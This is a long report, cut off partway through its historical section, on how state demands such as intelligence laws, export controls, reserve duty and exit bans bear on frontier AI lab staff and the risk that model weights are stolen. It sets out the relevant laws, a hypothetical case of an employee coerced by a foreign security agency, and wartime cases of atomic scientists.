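# What states can demand of AI lab staff, and what it means for model security

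## State demands on staff and why model weights are at stake

Governments make special demands on people whose knowledge matters to national security. They may conscript these people, bind them to secrecy, make them report foreign contacts, stop them from leaving the country, or keep foreigners away from the work. Nuclear physicists and rocket engineers faced such demands for much of the twentieth century. In 2025 and 2026, governments extended them to the staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

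A state claim is any demand a state makes on a person because of nationality, residence, past service or sensitive knowledge. People at frontier labs often face claims from more than one state. For example, a South Korean engineer in San Francisco works under American export law and may still owe military service in South Korea. The security worry is that a state will use its power over an employee to obtain the lab's most valuable asset, its model weights.

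### What a copied file gives away

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model performs well. The model's abilities are all stored in the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on weights because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that make a frontier model expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but has to pay for computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be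 able to infer it from the weights. The reason to steal a model is that running it costs far less than making it. The prices given here date from the GPT-4 era and are well out of date.

A lab also can't supervise how a thief uses its model. When it serves the model over the internet, it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off a customer, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy on somebody else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model leaking permanently. These were a Meta language model, leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so the person who leaks a model need not work for the lab or a spy agency.

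A thief who copies a model's weights still lacks some of what the lab has. The thief gets one model as it was on the day of the theft, while the lab goes on to train the next. A thief with few chips can serve few users. The thief also doesn't get the people who know how to build the model's successor.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares model weights with that knowledge, the techniques and design know-how behind them. Stolen weights provide a working capability at once, whereas know-how lets its holder build one model after another, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication could have improved every language model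 they trained afterwards, though they would not have had a model to run straight away. Such gains add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Weights and know-how also leave a lab by different routes. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. A lab can keep them on a few servers, watch for large transfers, and impose a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must approve a sensitive action. The architecture is far smaller and, RAND noted, can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran in May 2025 said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

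The difference between know-how and model weights matters because a state can often get know-how lawfully, by calling home a citizen who has it or forbidding one to leave. To get the weights, somebody has to break into the lab's systems or misuse authorised access to them.

### Five forms of state claim

1. Service. A service obligation is a duty to work for the state or its armed forces, in peace or on call-up. South Korea, for example, conscripts most of its young men.
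2. Clearance. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see secret information, and it carries lasting duties. American guidelines weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on a law and policy site.
3. Reporting. A reporting duty obliges a person to tell the state about contacts, travel, findings or requests from others. Holders of American clearances, for instance, must report their foreign travel.
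4. Exit control. This is a rule or order that stops a person leaving the country without permission. Chinese law allows the authorities to keep a citizen in the country on national security grounds.
5. A bar on access for other states' nationals. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to shut its own foreign staff out of two of its models, as Just Security recounts.

The access bar uses two terms from American export law. A foreign person is someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk can therefore count as an export. Companies in other controlled industries have long managed deemed exports with technology control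 plans, which are written rules on which employees may access controlled technology and how the company checks this. As part of such a plan, the company vets people by looking into their backgrounds, contacts and finances before and during their access to sensitive work.

The five demands affect the weights differently, and none of them requires staff to steal anything. A call-up may only take an employee away for a few months, but it also puts a skilled person under military orders. A reporting duty can reveal details of how a lab guards its systems, even if no files leave the building. Exit control keeps a person where the state can apply pressure. Clearances and access bars are meant to protect secrets, but a clearance also ties an employee to a government that may later disagree with the lab, and an access bar shuts out people who have done nothing wrong.

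### Willing, recruited and coerced insiders

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". This includes both spies and engineers who say too much at a conference.

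The motives of insiders who know what they are doing matter in practice. A willing insider acts on their own initiative, out of grievance, conviction or greed. Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the FBI, offered American secrets to Soviet intelligence unprompted. A recruited insider acts for a foreign service that approached them with money or an appeal to loyalty, sometimes before they had any access. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where she rose to senior Cuba analyst. A coerced insider acts against their employer because a state threatens them or their family.

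State claims on staff matter most when they are used for coercion, which some accounts of insider motives leave out. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance. Both RAND studies, by contrast, list extortion as a method of attack separate from bribery. The distinction affects which defences can work. A background check may turn up debts, odd contacts or resentment of the employer, but a coerced engineer may have none of these and may have been loyal until the threat came. Banerjee and Aarne count the threat of prosecution as some deterrent to insiders. That is reasonable for someone selling secrets, but prosecution is a much weaker deterrent for someone being coerced by police who can reach their parents.

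The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. For know-how, the 20 participants in the 2025 workshop ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks through people, as their top concern. These are judgements by small groups of specialists, and only two of RAND's 32 interviewees were interviewed as experts on insider threats. They are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they include no estimate of how often it happens.

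Insiders can also sabotage a model as well as steal it. Theft breaks confidentiality by giving someone else a copy, while sabotage breaks integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the model. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage that makes a model perform worse from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They rate states as the most likely attackers on integrity and insiders as moderately likely, and note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Whether a state prefers theft or sabotage probably depends on its position. A state that is behind in AI gains most from a copy, while one that fears a rival's military systems may prefer to sabotage them. RAND's scale of protection for weights, which runs from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the most capable states, deals with theft.

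### Where the researchers come from

American labs are exposed to other states' claims because people from abroad do so much of the country's AI research. The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that 70 percent of top AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The study covered 217 people who ranked in the top 100 by number of papers, citations or h-index (a score that combines the two), based on papers from 2010 to 2021. China accounted for 50 of them, India for 14, the United Kingdom for 10 and Taiwan for 9.

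Just Security dates the figure to July 2023, but the career data behind it end in September 2022. The figure also mostly covers professors. About 74 percent of the 217 held university posts while they published the work in question, and by September 2022 only 34 percent worked solely in industry. Most were late in their careers or retired. CSET had no data on citizenship, residency or visas. An American with an Oxford doctorate could count as foreign-educated. CSET did not count people as foreign if it could not establish their background.

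MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a wider group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, assigned each researcher a country of origin based on where they earned their first degree. Among those at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States, as VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports. In 2019 the shares were 27 and 31 percent. The share from all other countries therefore fell from 42 percent to 25, and most of the exposure to foreign states now involves China, the state that American security officials worry about most.

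Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) acknowledge in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that a first degree is a rough proxy for origin. It is an even rougher proxy for a state's hold on somebody. A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing may have been an American citizen for fifteen years, with no close family left in China. A Berkeley graduate may hold two passports and owe one of those countries military service. NeurIPS authors are also not representative of the people with access to weights, who include infrastructure engineers, security staff and contractors who may never write a paper.

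Sheehan and Zhuang also followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies, and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in 2023 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, which shows that expertise can cross a border without theft. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent by 2025. The two findings are compatible because they cover different groups. Established researchers have mostly stayed, while a growing share of those who train abroad go back.

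The supply of researchers is also shifting. Half of those who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. That share covers the whole conference, so it is weak evidence of who works in American labs.

Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have "many" Chinese employees working on AI, and the public record is not much more precise than that. Outsiders cannot tell how many people at a given lab are subject to a foreign state's claims, or how many of those can access the weights. Even a full count would show only how many people a state might try to press, not whether any state had tried or anyone had given in.

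### Three questions for the evidence

To judge whether these state demands on staff raise the chance that weights are stolen, we need cases in which a state used its leverage over an employee, and a rough estimate of how many insiders acted for other reasons.

States' countermeasures, such as vetting, clearances and restrictions on access, might stop a thief. They might also miss an insider who has been coerced, or push good researchers towards a rival.

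Even if one country's law lets a multinational lab refuse another state's demand, the lab may find it hard to refuse if it has staff or offices in that state, or if its employees have family there.

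## What national laws can require of an AI lab employee

The laws that apply to AI lab staff either compel them to do something for a state or forbid them to pass something to a foreign state. China's intelligence law and Israel's military reserve law compel action, while American export rules and Britain's National Security Act mostly forbid transfers. An employee with ties to two countries can be subject to both kinds of law, and may be unable to obey one without breaking the other.

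### China's intelligence law

China's legislature passed its first public statute on intelligence work, the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017), on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Three of its articles matter most to an employee. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work, "in accordance with the law", and to protect any secrets of that work they know. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask a particular organisation or citizen for the help they need. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations.

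Under Article 28, a person who obstructs intelligence work faces discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets of intelligence work, so an employee who tells their employer about a request takes a legal risk. The law also offers inducements, including rewards for major contributions and protection for helpers whose relatives are threatened.

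Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, made the best-known case for reading the law broadly, three weeks after it took effect. He compared it with China's Counterespionage Law of 2014, which mostly requires citizens to prevent spying, whereas the newer law requires them to help the state's own intelligence officers. Nothing in the newer law expressly allows a person to refuse. It doesn't define "intelligence" or distinguish obstruction from failure to help, so officials could treat a refusal as an offence. A citizen may complain about an officer who exceeds his powers, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending a demand while the complaint is considered.

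The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes much further, arguing that the law conscripted all Chinese people everywhere as intelligence collectors and that other countries should treat every Chinese citizen as a potential one. It bases this conclusion about more than a billion people on the wording of one article of the law, and doesn't identify any order given under it.

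Jeremy Daum reads the text more narrowly in his 2024 essay for China Law Translate, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He doubts that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make citizens gather or hand over information. The article has no penalty of its own, since the law's penalties apply only to obstruction. Its phrase about acting in accordance with law brings in other statutes, such as China's personal information law, which may limit what officials can request. Article 11, the closest the law comes to defining intelligence, describes information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. An American lab's training methods don't obviously fit that description.

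The argument from Article 11 is the weakest of these. Article 2 gives intelligence work a much wider purpose, including the country's economic and social development, and Article 10 covers work abroad as well as at home. A Chinese official could cite this text to call model weights a matter of national interest. The argument about penalties is stronger, because an official has little to threaten people with, at least on paper, if the duty carries no sanction.

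Daum thinks Chinese citizens would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services whatever the statute says, which is why he says in his title that it doesn't matter. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National Knowledge Centre on China, interprets the statute's wording differently but largely agrees about what would happen in practice. She reads the duty as broad and holds that it covers citizens who live abroad, but she thinks the law only confirmed an existing practice that rests on the power of the party-state rather than on any statute.

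They also largely agree on where the leverage comes from. Carlsson argues that family or property in China can matter more than a passport, so giving up Chinese citizenship doesn't guarantee protection. She cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who the Chinese authorities say is Chinese again. A list of staff with Chinese passports would therefore be a poor guide to which lab employees are exposed.

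Lawyers have argued about the law's reach abroad mostly on behalf of companies. The telecoms firm Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which held that Huawei's staff outside China were beyond the law's territorial jurisdiction. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the opinion's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also its deputy Party secretary. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens, but it relied on an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to interpret the text as a Chinese court would. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* holds that the duty binds citizens and companies "regardless of geographic boundaries".

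Beijing's statements leave individuals in a worse position than firms. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, told reporters that citizens and organisations had to assist intelligence work, but that China asks its companies to obey local law when abroad. He offered no similar assurance for citizens employed by foreign companies.

Chinese authorities can reach staff inside China more easily than staff abroad. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), the American government's counterintelligence office, warned that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms to assist the authorities. Article 16 of China's intelligence law allows intelligence officers to enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect files, according to the translation in the Government of Canada's *China's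 intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. Unlike Article 7, it isn't limited to citizens. A lab that opens an office in Beijing or Shanghai therefore exposes any files and systems that staff there can access.

No public case shows Chinese officials using the law on an employee abroad. Tanner was writing in July 2017, probably too early to have one, but Carlsson and The Cipher Brief don't cite one either, though both wrote years later and consider the law far-reaching. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because Article 7 requires anyone who receives a request to keep it secret. Still, anyone who says the law has turned lab staff into spies is relying only on its text.

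### How the deemed-export rule works

American export law comes at the same employee from the opposite direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls, doesn't ask foreign staff to do anything for the United States. It asks their employer to keep certain knowledge from them until the government has agreed to share it. The rule works in steps:

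1. The employer establishes which of its staff are foreign persons.
2. It assigns each foreign person to a country, which is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Where the answer is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.
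3. It checks whether the work involves controlled technology or source code, using the government's control list. Published information and the results of fundamental research are generally outside the controls. So is object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.
4. It asks whether sending the same technology to that country would need a licence. If it would, and no exception applies, so does showing it to the employee.
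5. It watches for a release. Letting someone inspect the technology counts, and so does a conversation or an email. Using a password to give somebody access needs the same permission as handing over the technology.

If a licence is necessary, the employer applies for one person at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for the person's passport, visa and work permit, a technology control plan, a letter explaining exactly what the person will do with the technology, and a résumé in which the employer must explain every gap. The résumé lists all citizenships, any family or property in the United States, and any military service, compulsory or not, including rank and activities. A former conscript in another country's signals intelligence may be unable to describe those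 activities without breaking that country's secrecy law.

BIS approves an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted to someone who shouldn't have it, and the employer accepts the conditions. The employee signs a statement that they understand the terms and won't pass the technology on. Each year the employer reports any change in the employee's job or immigration status. If the employee leaves, the employer tells BIS why and, if it knows, where they went. The licence lasts only as long as the visa and work permit, and the employee no longer needs one after getting a green card.

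The employer therefore knows everything in this case, and the employee knows that the government has a file. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an individual who commits a wilful violation can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million.

It is less clear how much of an AI lab's work the rule covers. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, under a code for technology. The entry also covers weights that a company trains abroad on American-controlled chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule, but the entry is still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. Just Security points out that a model's answers can also be controlled technology, depending on what somebody asks. An employee who tests an unreleased model for its knowledge of chemical weapons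 might receive controlled information that no colleague wrote down, and a lab can't always tell in advance whether that will happen.

Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employee who needs a licence must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Weapons-related data falls under separate, stricter rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

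### American duties that follow the person

The deemed-export rule stops knowledge from reaching foreigners. Another part of the same regulations restricts what Americans may do with their own skills, wherever they live. That part had long covered work on missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. BIS extended it to Chinese chipmaking in a rule published in the Federal Register on 13 October 2022, according to the National Law Review.

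The term "US person" in that rule covers permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens, so the rule applied to Chinese engineers with green cards who had returned to China to work. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a law firm's summary, warned at the time that it would become very difficult, if not impossible, for such people to hold engineering or technical support jobs at Chinese chip and supercomputing companies.

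The text now in force is narrower than that warning suggests. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of the rules, applies the chip provisions to people who authorise, deliver or service certain equipment and other items for Chinese chip production. The provisions exclude clerical work. They also exclude work for a company based in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a Chinese company owns most of it. An American engineer can therefore service a machine in a Chinese factory as the employee of a company from a partner country, but needs a licence to do the same job for a Chinese firm, which BIS refuses by default.

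The chip provisions don't cover training an AI model. A neighbouring paragraph is more likely to affect an AI researcher. It bars US persons from any service or employment that they know may assist military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. An American at a Beijing lab with military intelligence customers would need a licence, again with a presumption of refusal. BIS can also notify one named person that an activity needs a licence, and can do so orally if written notice follows within two working days.

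Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, also requires Americans with security clearances to report private foreign travel, contact with suspected foreign intelligence officers, and close continuing relationships with foreigners. They must also report attempts to coerce or blackmail them for secrets. Staff of private contractors report to their own company's security officer, who passes the information on, so the employer routinely learns of approaches. A person who fails to report can lose the clearance, and usually the job with it, and lying to the government about these matters is a crime. The directive covers only people with clearances, so an engineer at a frontier lab who has never held one doesn't have to report an approach under it, even if that engineer can copy the model weights.

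### Britain and Australia

Britain's National Security Act 2023 contains the offences most likely to apply to a lab employee in London who helps a foreign state. Obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power without authority carries up to 14 years in prison. Parliament drafted this offence with companies in mind, and it plainly suits model weights, which have commercial value because others don't have them. The maximum rises to life if the information is restricted to protect the country's safety or interests. Assisting a foreign intelligence service in its activities in the United Kingdom also carries up to 14 years, and covers any kind of conduct, including help that involves no documents.

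The Act binds everyone in the country, whatever their nationality, and parts of it apply to conduct abroad. Someone accused of assisting a foreign intelligence service can argue in their defence that they were complying with a legal obligation, but only one under UK law, so a duty under Chinese law wouldn't count. The Act doesn't stop employees from telling their employer about an approach, and failing to report one isn't an offence under it.

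Secrecy is a bigger issue under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Secretary can serve a notice that requires a telecommunications operator to build or keep a way for the authorities to access communications, or to take other steps for national security. The notice goes to the company, and neither the company nor its staff may disclose it without permission. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received one. Apple couldn't confirm this, but that month it withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users.

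The definition of an operator is broad enough that it might cover a lab with an online chatbot, although no public case has settled this. If it does, engineers who carried out such a notice would have to keep it secret from colleagues, and possibly from a foreign parent company. These notices are designed to obtain users' messages and data, and would be a clumsy way to obtain model weights.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets police and intelligence agencies ask or order a "designated communications provider" to help them access data. The definition covers a "person" who develops or supplies software that has users in Australia, and in legal drafting a person can be an individual or a company. Critics therefore feared that an agency could order a single programmer to weaken a product without the employer's knowledge.

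The wording of the Act gives this some support. It sets a penalty of about A$10 million at 2018 rates for companies that disobey a notice, and about A$50,000 for anyone else. Disclosing a notice can bring five years in prison, with exceptions for getting legal advice and for carrying out the notice. The Department of Home Affairs replied that agencies would address notices to the company, not its employees, and that the smaller penalty was for sole traders. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, accepted that the definition of a provider needed tightening. He recommended amending it so that an individual would count as a provider only if they were a sole trader.

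The dispute has drawn attention away from powers that explicitly cover employees. Under section 3LA of the Crimes Act, which the 2018 Act toughened, a magistrate can order a computer's system administrator, or an employee of its owner, to help police access the computer under a search warrant. Refusing is punishable by up to ten years in prison if the warrant concerns a serious offence. The 2018 Act gave the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, a similar power. An Australian official who needed one engineer's cooperation would probably find these powers more useful than a strained reading of "provider".

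### Israeli reserve duty

Israel's claim on technology workers is the most open of those described here and has the best evidence of use. The Reserve Service Law of 2008 limits how long the army can keep former conscripts on reserve duty, but lets the government exceed those limits with emergency call-ups. Failure to report is a military offence that can lead to prison. The employer always knows about the service because the employee is absent from work. The law restricts dismissal during and just after service.

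After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's army called up about 360,000 reservists. Industry estimates that autumn put the share of Israeli high-tech workers called up at 10 to 15 percent, or between 40,000 and 60,000 of about 400,000. These rough figures from the first weeks of the war don't separate people who build AI models from other technology workers, but they show that a state can legally and openly remove a noticeable part of a company's staff within days.

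At least one AI developer operates under Israel's reserve duty law. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Reserve duty gives the army a claim on an engineer's time and labour, but not on the employer's files. The subtler difficulty for a lab is that some reservists return to intelligence units, where they serve under orders and military secrecy, and cannot say what they worked on when they come back.

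### A request in London

It is easiest to see how these laws conflict by considering one employee. Suppose a Chinese citizen works in London, on a British work visa, for an American-owned lab. She helps run the servers that store the model weights. An official from a Chinese security agency calls to ask how the lab protects the weights and which of her colleagues have access to them. He mentions her parents in Nanjing and asks her to keep the call secret.

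| State | What its law requires | What it could punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Help intelligence work when asked; keep the request secret | Refusing, if officials call that obstruction; telling the lab or the British police | 15 days' detention, or a criminal sentence if prosecutors find a crime |
| United Kingdom | Give no trade secrets to a foreign power and no help to its intelligence service | Describing the lab's protections; possibly just naming colleagues | 14 years, or life if the information is restricted to protect national security |
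| United States | Release no controlled technology to China without a licence | Passing on controlled technology | 20 years and a $1 million fine |

Her employment contract almost certainly forbids the disclosure too, and the lab could dismiss her and sue. Refusing and reporting the call would break no British or American law, but Chinese law may punish her for either. The only section of the American regulations on this sort of conflict doesn't help her, because it provides that complying with a foreign law relieves nobody of the duty to comply with American law, and vice versa.

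The table understates the Chinese penalties, which look light beside the others. If prosecutors decided that the request was a state secret, telling a foreign employer about it could fall under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, which covers supplying secrets to foreigners and carries sentences of up to life. But China can't arrest anyone in London, and Britain has no extradition treaty with it, so the threat works only if she goes back or if China puts pressure on her parents.

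So it matters whether British law would excuse her for giving in. English law recognises duress when someone threatens death or serious injury to the accused or to people close to them. A threat to her father's pension wouldn't be enough. In 2012 the Court of Appeal also doubted whether a threat of false imprisonment would be enough, and detention is perhaps the threat to her parents she would most likely fear. She might well be guilty, though a judge could take the pressure into account at sentencing.

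American law raises a second difficulty, over how she got access in the first place. If the London office shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, the regulations treat this as a deemed reexport, a transfer from Britain to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Activities that are not deemed reexports* sets out ways for a foreign office to do this without a licence. One is for her to hold a British security clearance. Another is for the lab to screen her for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, as Mondaq notes. Her nationality alone doesn't rule her out, but these contacts include regular travel to such a country, a residence there, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals, which on a literal reading would cover telephoning her parents. An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a diversion risk unless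 BIS decides otherwise.

The call from the security agency would be such a contact, even though she didn't seek it. If she reports it, she gives her employer a reason to take away her access, and perhaps her job. So the American rule, meant to keep technology from China, gives her some reason to say nothing, as the Chinese official asked her to.

If she had permanent residence in Britain, BIS would treat her as British under the deemed-reexport rule, because it goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The London office could then show her whatever it was allowed to show a British colleague. China would still regard her as its citizen, and her parents would still live in Nanjing.

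### How often states use these powers

The penalties in these states' statutes are a bad guide to which state puts more pressure on lab staff. China's intelligence law, with its 15 days' detention, would rank near the bottom by penalty, and Britain's near the top. But statutes set out what officials may do, not how often they do it or to whom, and the most worrying kinds of pressure don't need a statute.

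Some of these laws leave records of their use. BIS holds an application naming the employee for every deemed-export licence. Australia's home affairs minister must publish yearly totals of the requests and notices that police agencies issue under the 2018 Act, though not ASIO's. The Israeli army has records of whom it called up. There is no public count of how often China has used Article 14 of its intelligence law, and people who described what officials asked of them would risk punishment. Evidence about that kind of pressure has to come mainly from court cases and from the archives of states that made similar demands on their scientists in the past.

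## How states treated scientists in weapons programmes: the historical record

Governments have made nearly all of these demands before, of people who built bombs and rockets. Between 1940 and 1980 they called scientists home, swore them to secrecy, had them followed, barred them from their own work and stopped them from leaving the country. In October 1946 the Soviet Union set out to carry off 2,200 German specialists in one operation. Many of the files are now open, and they show fairly fully what each state wanted, what the scientists did and which secrets leaked.

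### The French at the Montreal Laboratory

The wartime laboratory in Montreal is the closest historical parallel to a multinational AI lab. At the end of 1942, Britain moved part of its atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, to Montreal to be close to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Canada hosted the laboratory, Britain ran it, the Americans controlled much of the information it needed, and several of its senior scientists were French.

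Two of the Frenchmen, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, had worked in Paris for Frédéric Joliot, whose group was at the forefront of research on nuclear chain reactions in 1939. Joliot stayed when France fell in June 1940, but Halban and Kowarski left for England with 26 cans of heavy water, which the group needed to build a reactor. Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt joined the project later.

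Britain employed French scientists on Tube Alloys, its atomic bomb project, knowing that they intended to remain French. Delime's (2022) thesis, *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, which is based on British, French and American archives, quotes an October 1944 paper by Wallace Akers, the project's director. Akers explained that radar work had taken all of Britain's own physicists, so the project had to use foreigners. Most of the foreigners at Montreal had taken British citizenship, but the French had always made it clear that they would not, and all of them had drawn closer to the Free French, General de Gaulle's movement in exile.

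Under their contracts in the summer of 1944, Guéron and Goldschmidt remained members of a French scientific mission, which lent them to a British government research department for a year. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's new director, wanted long commitments from them and promised in return to help them make short visits home once it was safe. That June, Guéron also wrote a formal letter placing himself at the disposal of France's provisional government for any assignment. He therefore had duties to both states, but he had sworn an oath of secrecy that kept him from telling the French government about his work for the British.

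Guéron, Auger and Goldschmidt agreed to break the oath when de Gaulle visited Ottawa on 11 July 1944. They asked for ten minutes alone with him but got three, and only Guéron went in. He told de Gaulle that the Americans were building an extraordinarily powerful uranium weapon, would have it within a year for use against Japan, and would gain a great advantage from it after the war. He said France should restart its own research as soon as possible.

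No French official had ordered any of this. De Gaulle's delegate in Canada arranged the meeting without knowing what it was about. Guéron thought de Gaulle's hostility to Washington was "mad" and hoped the news would make him more realistic. Goldschmidt feared an American monopoly, and wrote that the Americans' habit of treating the French as potential traitors had helped push them into the offence. Both men were justifying themselves decades later, in a 1978 interview and a 1987 book, so Goldschmidt's complaint about American distrust deserves some caution. The meeting itself is not in doubt, since de Gaulle mentioned it in his war memoirs.

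General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared a leak of this sort. When Guéron got permission to visit Paris that October, Groves sent a major to follow him around Europe. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted to refuse exit visas to seven scientists connected with the project. Akers and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, resisted. Anderson argued that the French had been loyal, that Britain could not treat them as prisoners, and that the information would reach Joliot sooner or later. Anderson also had a practical motive, because Cockcroft had told London he could not do without Guéron and Goldschmidt.

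Guéron met Joliot in Paris and, by his own account, did not mention uranium. Halban visited a few weeks later and did discuss it with Joliot. Groves's agents questioned Halban when he returned to London. In a memoir extracted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025), Groves recalled concluding that Halban had given Joliot "vital information" about American research. In February 1945 Joliot warned Anderson that France would turn to Russia if Britain and America shut it out. But Delime found that the meeting reassured Anderson, because Joliot clearly had only a vague idea of the scale of the American effort. The leak was therefore probably smaller than Groves believed.

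Groves had meanwhile proposed that if Joliot turned down the Allies' terms, Halban, Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt should be put "in confinement in Canada" and allowed to communicate with nobody. He suggested this within days of describing Guéron as "a man of very high integrity" with a strong loyalty to the project. The British representatives questioned whether it was legal. In the end Halban lost his post and agreed to stay in North America until at least January 1946, while the others went on working. In September 1945 Kowarski's team started the first working reactor outside the United States. Goldschmidt devised a way of extracting plutonium because the Americans would not share theirs.

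Then France asked for its scientists back. De Gaulle's government created an atomic energy commission in October 1945, and Auger formally asked the British whether they objected to his joining it. They did not object. Kowarski led the building of the first French reactor, which started up in December 1948, and France tested a bomb in 1960. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a summary of Delime's thesis on a French military history site, credits the French reactor almost entirely to the five exiles. This overstates their role, but they did form the core of the new commission. Most of what France gained from Montreal was knowledge that scientists lawfully brought home in their memories, and France had every right to employ them.

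### Fuchs and Hall

According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, historians usually rank two men as the Soviet Union's most important atomic spies. The Soviet Union had no claim on either man, since neither was a Soviet citizen or had ever worked for the Soviet state, but both sought out Soviet intelligence officers.

Klaus Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis in 1933. Britain naturalised him and cleared him to work on Tube Alloys from 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog. In 1942 he offered his services to the Russians, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 and later became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

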